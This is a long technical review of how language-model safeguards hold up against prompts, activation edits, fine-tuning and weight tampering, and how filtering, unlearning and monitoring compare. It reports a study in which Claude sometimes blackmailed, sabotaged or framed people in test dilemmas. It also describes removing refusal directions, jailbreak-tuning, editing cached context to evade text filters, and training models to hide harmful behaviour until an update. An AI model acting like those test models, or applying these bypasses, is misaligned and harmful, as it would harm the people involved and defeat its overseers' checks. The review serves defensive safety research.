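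The linear classifier of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues is a check of this kind, although it reads the model's own activations. It stopped nearly all harmful answers at every length tested, up to 2,500 tokens, and cut the success rates of several well-known prompt attacks from over 50% to under 3%. It rarely blocked harmless answers. Anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave it out, as with other filters.

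### Training that carries over to new situations

Safety training can also fail without an attacker, when a model meets a situation that its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes misbehaved in such tests. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without the tools available in the dilemmas.

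Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining in situations that safety training doesn't cover. Pretraining data include many stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour considerably, even though the stories were not written to match the tests.

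Demonstrations of good behaviour alone helped much less. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A much smaller set of conversations did equally well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself had no opportunity to misbehave. Three million tokens of these conversations brought the rate down to about 1%, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude revised them to fit its constitution.

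In a separate experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for developers but isn't evidence of tamper resistance, because the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas an attacker would train the model towards harmful behaviour.

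These results show that safety training can change behaviour in situations it didn't cover, which a change limited to the opening words of a refusal wouldn't explain. They don't show that the training has removed harmful behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but a test can't distinguish a very low probability from zero. With no failures in 1,000 independent trials, for example, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. The dilemmas were also fixed in advance, while an attacker can revise a prompt after every refusal.

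## Safeguards trained to survive tampering, tested at each level of access

Someone who has a model's weights can usually remove ordinary safety training with a short run of fine-tuning, without having to find the right prompt. Most tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this by simulating such attacks during training and correcting the model wherever they succeed. These methods mainly target changes to the weights, so whether they also protect a model against prompts or changes to its activations is a separate question.

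### Fine-tuning attacks inside the training loop

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best-known of these methods. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and runs two nested loops. The inner loop takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful data, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become, then adjusts the original so that the next copy will be safer after fine-tuning.

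If θ stands for the model's weights and d for the change that a simulated attack makes to them, the outer loop minimises

λ₁ E[L_TR(θ + d)] + λ₂ L_retain(θ).

L_TR is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and E averages over the simulated attacks. L_retain is high when the original model predicts ordinary text badly or when its activations on that text have drifted. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

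Calculating how each adjustment to θ would alter the whole simulated attack takes a lot of computation, so TAR treats d as fixed. Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 3, and the attack lowers it to 1, so d = −2. If the attacked copy would be safer with a weight slightly above 1, TAR raises θ slightly above 3. This assumes that the next attack will also lower the weight by 2, although an attack from a new starting point may move it further.

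The choice of L_TR also matters. An earlier method maximized the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be maximally uncertain about the next token, and the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR mainly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, a Llama 3 8B model with TAR answered an average of 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Models with four other safeguards scored between 61.3% and 66.0%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. TAR also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions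 by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three fields.

TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Even on biosecurity, four of the 26 attacks clearly succeeded, bringing the score back to about 60% or more, which the average doesn't show. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied against methods such as LoRA and some attacks unlike those used in the inner loop of training.

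Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR could fail even against attacks from its original tests. They used the released model and the official code, and ran each of three attacks five times. Changing only the random seed made TAR fail in some runs. Small changes to the training code or to the format of the test questions could also change the result drastically.

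This is a risk for any method that trains against a sample of weight changes. A new random seed produces a slightly different weight change, which the sample may not have covered. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to a stated kind of attack, as makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

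### A network that writes hostile adapters

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork. Like Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork takes a model's activations as input and outputs a low-rank adapter, but it learns to produce adapters that make the model comply with harmful requests.

The two networks train in turns. First the hypernetwork learns to write adapters that make the model favour a harmful answer over a refusal. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed, and the model learns to favour the refusal even with the adapter attached. If s and h are the log-probabilities of the safe and harmful answers with the adapter in place, the model minimises

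−log σ(s − h),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The hypernetwork minimises the same expression with s and h swapped. The model also practises ordinary tasks with the adapter removed, so that learning to resist attacks interferes less with its other abilities.

Generating an adapter takes a single pass through the hypernetwork, which requires much less compute than simulating a fine-tuning run. The hypernetwork is also differentiable, so we can calculate how changing the model would change the attack, whereas TAR has to treat the attack as fixed.

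Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with up to 27 billion parameters on data that was one-fifth harmful. On average, models with AntiDote then gave harmful answers 7.4% of the time, compared with 29.0% for TAR and 38.6% for models with ordinary training. Booster, a defence that penalises weights from which a harmful training step would make quick progress, came close at 9.6% and did slightly better than AntiDote on one model. AntiDote models did about as well as the others on the ordinary tasks in the data.

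They also ran 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts and changes to activations and weights. AntiDote had low rates of harmful answers on most of them, but it did slightly worse than Booster and TAR on some prompts that surround a harmful request with innocuous material. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that such prompts fool the hypernetwork by making the model's activations look normal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the hypernetwork serves as the attacker during training and is absent when the finished model processes a prompt.

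Like a token patch, an AntiDote adapter is a low-rank change that depends on the model's input, so AntiDote's simulated attacks are closer to token patches than TAR's are. Learning to resist such adapters might also help against prompts. But the training covers only the adapters the hypernetwork has learned to produce, and nobody has checked whether these resemble the patches that match jailbreaks. AntiDote's good results against prompts are weak evidence that resisting adapters helps, because the training also teaches refusal directly.

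### Attacks tuned to each model

Hossain and colleagues did not include AntiDote in TamperBench, but they tested Booster and TAR under much stronger attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they ran an automated search of 40 trials and kept the most harmful result that preserved most of the model's ability. Without a limit on lost ability, the search can find models that comply with everything but have lost much of their ability. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18% without the limit.

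Among the five hardened models, all based on Llama 3 8B, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also reduced the knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Che and colleagues found a similar loss of ability in TAR models trained to forget dangerous biology. The best of these scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

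CRL, a defence that reorganises a model's internal representations of harmful content, kept the model's ability intact. It lowered the average harm score after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but malicious attacks raised the score to an average of 0.85 with or without CRL.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with eight billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful:

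| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Varied; Booster cost the Llama model 0.14 on the knowledge test |
| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two models | Some loss, which tuning could reduce |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | Llama's knowledge scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

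An earlier summary of TamperBench named a method called Triplet as a leading defence, but the full version names no winner.

Some defences helped against a weaker attack that used fewer training steps and only a little harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for this case, it cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison, tuned or not, still scored at least 0.82. The difference between the two attacks helps explain why Booster did so well in the tests by Sanyal and colleagues, where most of the fine-tuning data was harmless. AntiDote's figures come from those same tests, so they don't show that it would survive TamperBench.

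Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *One Step to the Side* that researchers have mostly tested recent defences against fixed attacks, which take no account of the defence. An attacker who knows how a defence works can adapt to it.

Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary test, where fine-tuning a low-rank adapter on harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. TamperBench has so far covered only safeguards based on refusal, not approaches such as Deep Ignorance that keep dangerous text out of the pretraining data.

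The most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. Weaknesses at these two levels of access can therefore compound.

### Whether resistance carries over between levels

For any prompt, some series of weight changes can match its effect, so the best possible attack through the weights is at least as strong as the best possible prompt. Real attackers find neither, since they use particular methods with limited effort, and the theorem doesn't show how those methods compare.

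Che and colleagues provide the most extensive comparison. They used eight unlearning methods to make versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case about dangerous biology. They tested 65 models, including one released by Tamirisa and colleagues, and tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through the prompt and six through activations or weights.

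For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning was at least as strong as this attack for 60 of the models.

A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how well a model will resist prompts nobody has thought of yet. But the estimate was too optimistic for five models in the second test. The comparison may also favour fine-tuning, because each prompt attack had to find one text that worked for every question, while a real attacker can write a new prompt for each request. The 65 models are also not independent, since all but one are checkpoints from eight training runs and all descend from the same Llama model.

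Resistance to prompts, by contrast, was a poor predictor of resistance to fine-tuning. Representation rerouting, a method that redirects a model's activations on harmful inputs, had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness. The model trained with it scored 26% on the biology questions, 28% after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best attack on activations or weights, compared with 70% for the original model. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

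Some gentler forms of tampering did help predict how well prompt attacks would succeed. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text worked best on roughly the same models that prompt attacks did. Adding tampering results to those from other prompt attacks improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. Harmful fine-tuning was less informative, perhaps because it succeeded against nearly every model.

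The models in these tests had unlearned knowledge. Che and colleagues repeated the tests on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained for robust refusal. Fine-tuning was again usually stronger than prompts, but with so few models they found no reliable correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the same model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning and to removal of the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified, an attack that requires no training. They also built a defence called ART that simulates this removal during training, much as TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

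| Safeguard | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| RepNoise | 76% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 57% | 79% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% |

SEAM is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards noise, and Vaccine trains the model to tolerate disturbances to its internal vectors. TAR and Vaccine, the two defences that helped most against fine-tuning, also gave some protection when the refusal direction was removed. ART gave the most protection against that removal but none against fine-tuning.

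Kuo and colleagues made the second attack permanent by editing the weights, so both columns describe weight changes. Resistance to one kind of weight change didn't guarantee resistance to another, even at the same level of access. This is another reason not to expect training against fine-tuning to protect against the patches that correspond to prompts.

The results for TAR also depended heavily on the test. In the paper's main experiment, removing the refusal direction succeeded 26% of the time against TAR, compared with 83% in the other experiment on the same set of requests. Both experiments tried many variants of the attack, and the main one counted a request as broken if any of 96 worked. The best single variant, chosen in advance on other requests, succeeded 6% of the time against TAR and 58% against SEAM. TAR's resistance again came with a loss of capability, as it scored 47% on a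 test of general knowledge, compared with 68% for the undefended model. On one of the three sets of harmful requests, it also gave harmful answers 29% of the time before any attack, while the undefended model did so 7% of the time.

Supplying the first words of the answer had a smaller effect in the main experiment. A single fixed opening raised the success rate from 5% to 9% for TAR and from 2% to 6% for SEAM. Smaller models were sometimes more vulnerable. On a model with three billion parameters, the rate for SEAM rose from 3% to 20%. Kuo and colleagues note that openings designed for the purpose might have a larger effect.

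*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three models against attacks that leave the weights unchanged: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One family of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with a supplied opening for the model's answer, and the other removed the refusal direction from the activations. Both led to substantially more harmful answers, including from models with safeguards meant to make fine-tuning harder. Because the first family uses two levels of access, its success doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold against a user who can only write a prompt.

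None of this conflicts with the equivalences between prompts and weight changes, because these safeguards don't protect against every weight change that a prompt can match. A safeguard that blocks fine-tuning by making it slow or destructive may never be triggered by a prompt, because prompting involves no training.

### Models that answer alike and change differently

Resistance to prompts doesn't imply resistance to weight changes either. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing only a model's inputs and outputs can't certify how the model will behave after an update, even if the tester can try every possible input.

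The theorem concerns a set of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give. A model is aligned before an update if it gives none of these answers. It is robustly aligned for some training data if it still gives none of them after one gradient step of any size on that data. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, alignment before the update never guarantees robust alignment, whatever the forbidden pairs and however harmless the data.

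The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If both weights are 1, it returns its input unchanged. A second model with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 does the same, so nobody can tell the two apart by querying them.

Both models now take one training step on a harmless example in which the input 1 should give 1.1. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. For the input 1, the first model then returns about 1.02 and the second about 2.00. If outputs above 1.5 count as harmful, the same training step makes only the second model harmful. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the second model's large w₁ gives w₂ a large gradient. The step raises w₂ from 0.1 to 0.2, which doubles the output.

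In a larger network, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and any invertible matrix A gives another pair with the same product:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

After one step of size η, the product changes by approximately

−η [W₂S⁻¹W₂ᵀG + GW₁ᵀSW₁], where S = AᵀA

and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. The matrix A has no effect on the model's current answers, but it does affect this change. Bakman and colleagues prove that, if the network has enough hidden units, someone can choose A so that one step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in this way grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

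The same freedom complicates any guarantee that a model stays safe under every weight change up to a certain size. Suppose a context shifts the input of the two small models from 1 to 1.5. Reproducing this shift by changing w₁ requires adding 0.5 in the first model and 5 in the second. A guarantee for changes to w₁ of up to 1 would therefore cover this context in the first model but not in the second, although both models give the same output for every input.

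To test the idea on language models, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well until a harmless update and badly afterwards, the reverse of TAR's aim. They then took one gradient step on 32 harmless samples. The table shows the share of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Data used for the one step | Llama | Fragile Llama | Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
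|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The 32 samples used to create the fragility | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other samples from the same dataset | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| A different set of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one, so someone choosing between them on this test would have picked the wrong model. The fragility usually carried over when the update used other instruction data, but barely when it used mathematics problems. On two other sets of harmful requests, the first update in the table made about half of the fragile models' answers unsafe. Similar training could hide dishonesty, or the recall of information that a model had supposedly forgotten, until the update.

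The ordinary models changed little, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises by accident. Their fragile language models differ slightly from the originals even before the update, because the training doesn't use the exact construction in the proof. A thorough enough test might catch this difference, so whoever trains such a model could include any known test in the training. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of testing. An evaluator with access to the weights can apply updates and test the model again, but the results cover only the updates tried.

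A defender can exploit the same freedom. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) greatly enlarge part of a weight matrix and insert a layer that cancels the effect. The model's answers stay the same, but its loss becomes much steeper in some directions. Gradient descent then needs very small steps to remain stable, and these make little progress in every other direction. Converting a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

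Unlike TAR or AntiDote, this method comes with a proof that it slows training, as long as nobody is trying to defeat it. But Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training, with effort that grows only linearly with model size. This limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. They conclude that protection against a determined attacker will have to work in some other way.

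## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of training refusal

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights and is meant to stop the model from using it. Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the weights, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals can't extract it.

Suppose a model has memorised a ten-digit telephone number, and safety training has taught it to keep the number secret. A prompt or a patch only has to make the model reveal it, which in principle takes one bit. If the model has never seen the number, someone has to supply all ten digits, or about 33 bits (log₂ 10¹⁰), which requires already having the number.

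The equivalence between prompts and weight changes doesn't help an attacker obtain knowledge the model lacks. A rank-one patch can easily store a 33-bit number, but someone has to know the number to compute the patch or write the matching prompt.

Removing most dangerous knowledge is less clear-cut than removing a stranger's telephone number, which nobody can work out by reasoning. A capable model may be able to derive part of a missing method from other things it knows.

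### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. They measured the models' knowledge of this material with WMDP-Bio, the proxy questions on biosecurity that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to test TAR.

The filter has two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. It kept every document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which cleared about 91.6% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could review the rest. The whole process took less than 1% of the compute used to train a model.

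The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining (500 billion tokens) and 9.4% in a final phase (50 billion tokens) with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they hid the choices and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. Filtered models scored no better than chance on this test. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, which reroutes activations and did best among the unlearning methods in Che and colleagues' comparison, lowered the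 score further.

The researchers then used both LoRA and full fine-tuning to train the models on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics, over about 10,000 steps. Filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles about general subjects. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breaking soon stopped working. These articles teach a model very little about making viruses more infectious, so if training on them restores the right answers, the knowledge was already in the weights. Harmless fine-tuning is therefore a useful test of whether a safeguard has removed knowledge or only suppressed it.

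Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But the models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and they didn't train any of the models to follow instructions. The results therefore show that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but they don't show how it would affect a model capable of guiding someone through laboratory work.

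They also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents to include errors, then mixed these versions into the last phase of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

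### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning happens after pretraining, so it takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data. But its effects are much easier to reverse, as Che and colleagues showed in fine-tuning tests.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared unlearning with filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. They then applied RMU to one filtered model. RMU is a common unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. They trained another filtered model with their own method, DETER, which interrupts pretraining every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

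They next fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for models with about one billion parameters. The middle column shows how much worse each model did on medical questions than the unfiltered model before the attack, measured by the loss on the correct answers.

| Method | Extra loss on medical questions | PubMed tokens needed |
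|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU made the model the worst at medicine before the attack, yet it added only 50,000 tokens to the number needed to recover that ability. A low score is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is gone. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. Recovery took 3 times as many tokens as with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at one billion. DETER had little effect on general ability, although the model became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

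These numbers are all far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The measure probably explains part of the difference, because a model can get better at predicting PubMed articles by picking up their vocabulary and layout, without learning the facts needed to answer a question. The unfiltered models in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment were also small, so the filtered models had less medical knowledge to catch up with. Still, their results are a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a general figure for how much fine-tuning filtered models can withstand.

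More careful filtering helps because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

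Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it. Models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered data, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

### Knowledge supplied in the context

A model trained on data with dangerous knowledge filtered out can still use that knowledge when it appears in the context. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the context. Circuit breaking interfered with their ability to use the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract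 in its context.

This test shows little more than that filtered models can look up an answer. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Using a long technical document to solve a new problem is harder, and a model with gaps in its background knowledge might do it badly.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *UnUnlearning* that context can bring back what unlearning removes. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model must keep "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so a user can restore the concept by describing a tiger as a big, striped cat.

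The argument applies even to exact unlearning, which gives the same model as training without the unwanted data, so filtering the training data has the same weakness. Removing the axioms as well would prevent the reconstruction, but then the model couldn't reason about zebras either. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs, although they expect such filters to have limits too.

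How serious this is depends on how much the user has to supply. A short definition is enough to restore the tiger because the model already has all its parts. But many details of a laboratory method don't follow from textbook biology. Researchers found them by trial and error, so a user can't restore them with a short definition and has to find them and put them in the prompt. The argument is strongest where a model can derive the dangerous result from harmless knowledge.

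### Skills that general ability can rebuild

Hacking seems to be such a case. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

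With the cuts, the new model scored 47.7 percentage points higher than its predecessor, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained without them. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Differences in ability can be hard to see in scores near the top of a test, so harder tasks might have separated the two versions more clearly.

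In the launch post on Kimi's website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company cut security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks in both. The model still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining, so this did not test filtering from the start of pretraining.

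But with that earlier knowledge, Kimi K3 solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the later improvement therefore came from training that Moonshot had tried to clear of security data. Some relevant material may have remained, but general coding practice is a likely cause. Finding a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it might fail and testing that guess, which is also how programmers fix ordinary bugs. A developer can't remove the parts of this skill without also removing the ability to debug, which corresponds to the zebra in Shumailov and colleagues' example.

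The test also gave the model much of the specific knowledge it needed. According to Maier, the model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts. Real attackers can often get the source code of widely used software too, so a model's lack of knowledge about a particular flaw is only a small obstacle.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company. It didn't aim to make the model harmless. Moonshot reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could already download a slightly better model.

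### What the attacker has to bring

Filtering makes the attacker supply the missing knowledge through a prompt, a search tool or training data. The computing is cheap, since the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and renting them for that long would cost roughly a hundred dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues think good data will be harder to get. They point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable help from experts. The $200,000 is a loose guide, because it includes writing expert test questions and covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. Only one attacker has to pay if that person shares the data or the fine-tuned model, and nobody has to if an equally capable unfiltered model is available.

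Searching takes even less effort when the information is public. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a language model then offers limited extra help, since people could search for themselves. This is true of finding a fact, but less true of understanding it. A novice who has found a technical paper may still need someone to explain it and work out why an experiment failed, and a filtered model that knows enough general biology might be able to do that.

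Filtering is therefore most useful against harms that depend on precise facts that are rare in ordinary text, hard to derive and hard to collect. Some of the knowledge needed for biological weapons fits this description. An untrained attacker may not know which facts are missing or be able to tell whether a source is right. Developers have a similar problem because researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

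Leaving dangerous data out of training gives less protection when the data are easy to download. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Public databases contain large numbers of viral sequences, so an attacker mainly needs computing power and the skill to use it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) therefore measures resistance by the compute needed to regain the lost ability.

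Filtering training data gives weak protection against hacking, because much of the skill comes from general programming ability. It gives even less against harassment or hateful text, which take no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and examples in a prompt could still get them to misbehave.

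## Which levels of access need monitoring

When developers can't keep a harmful ability out of a model or train refusals that always hold, they can still monitor how people use it. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, because it handles every prompt and answer, but not if other people run the model from published weights.

| What the user alters | How long the change lasts | What the developer can see | Who can still intervene |
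|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | One conversation, unless the user sends it again | All the text and all the activations | The developer, at any point in the answer |
| The start of the answer | The rest of that conversation | The same, including which words the user supplied | The developer, who can also stop accepting supplied openings |
| Activations or stored context state | As long as the software keeps applying the change | Nothing, if the user runs the model | Whoever controls the machine |
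| Weights, through a fine-tuning service | Every conversation with the fine-tuned version | The training data, the new weights and all later use | The developer, who can reject the data or withdraw the model |
| Weights, directly | Permanently, in every copy | Nothing | Companies that host or distribute copies, and the people an attacker targets |

Stored context state is the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the software keeps to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Someone who runs the model can edit these vectors or load ones computed from a different text. The model then continues from a context that doesn't match the visible text, so a filter that checks only that text may find nothing wrong.

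How long a change lasts affects when a provider can check for it. A fine-tuned model stays the same between conversations, so the provider can test it before anyone uses it. The same is true of a static patch, even one made from a prompt. But a new prompt doesn't exist until a user sends it, so the provider has to check it while the model is running.

### What the equivalences imply for monitoring

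If a prompt can do what a small fine-tune does, a provider who monitors only fine-tuning leaves a gap. Experiments, not the token-patch theorem, show that this gap is real. For example, a dozen harmful examples in the context considerably weakened GPT-5.4's safeguards without changing its weights.

Monitoring only prompts can also miss harmful uses of a fine-tuned model. The model may comply with a harmful request written in plain words, which a filter that looks for the odd wording of jailbreaks would not catch. An answer is equally harmful whether a prompt or fine-tuning produced it, so checking answers can cover both, as long as the answers pass through the provider's servers.

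The second inference is that an activation monitor always has some difference to look for when a context changes the model's next-token probabilities, however well an attacker disguises the text. The model computes those probabilities from the last token's final activation vector, so with fixed weights, a context can change them only by changing that vector.

But the difference may be hard to interpret. Suppose harmful contexts produce the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while harmless ones produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear classifier can separate the two groups, because both have the same average. Multiplying the two entries does separate them, giving 1 for the harmful contexts and −1 for the harmless ones. The vectors contain the information, but the theorem doesn't specify which calculation will extract it.

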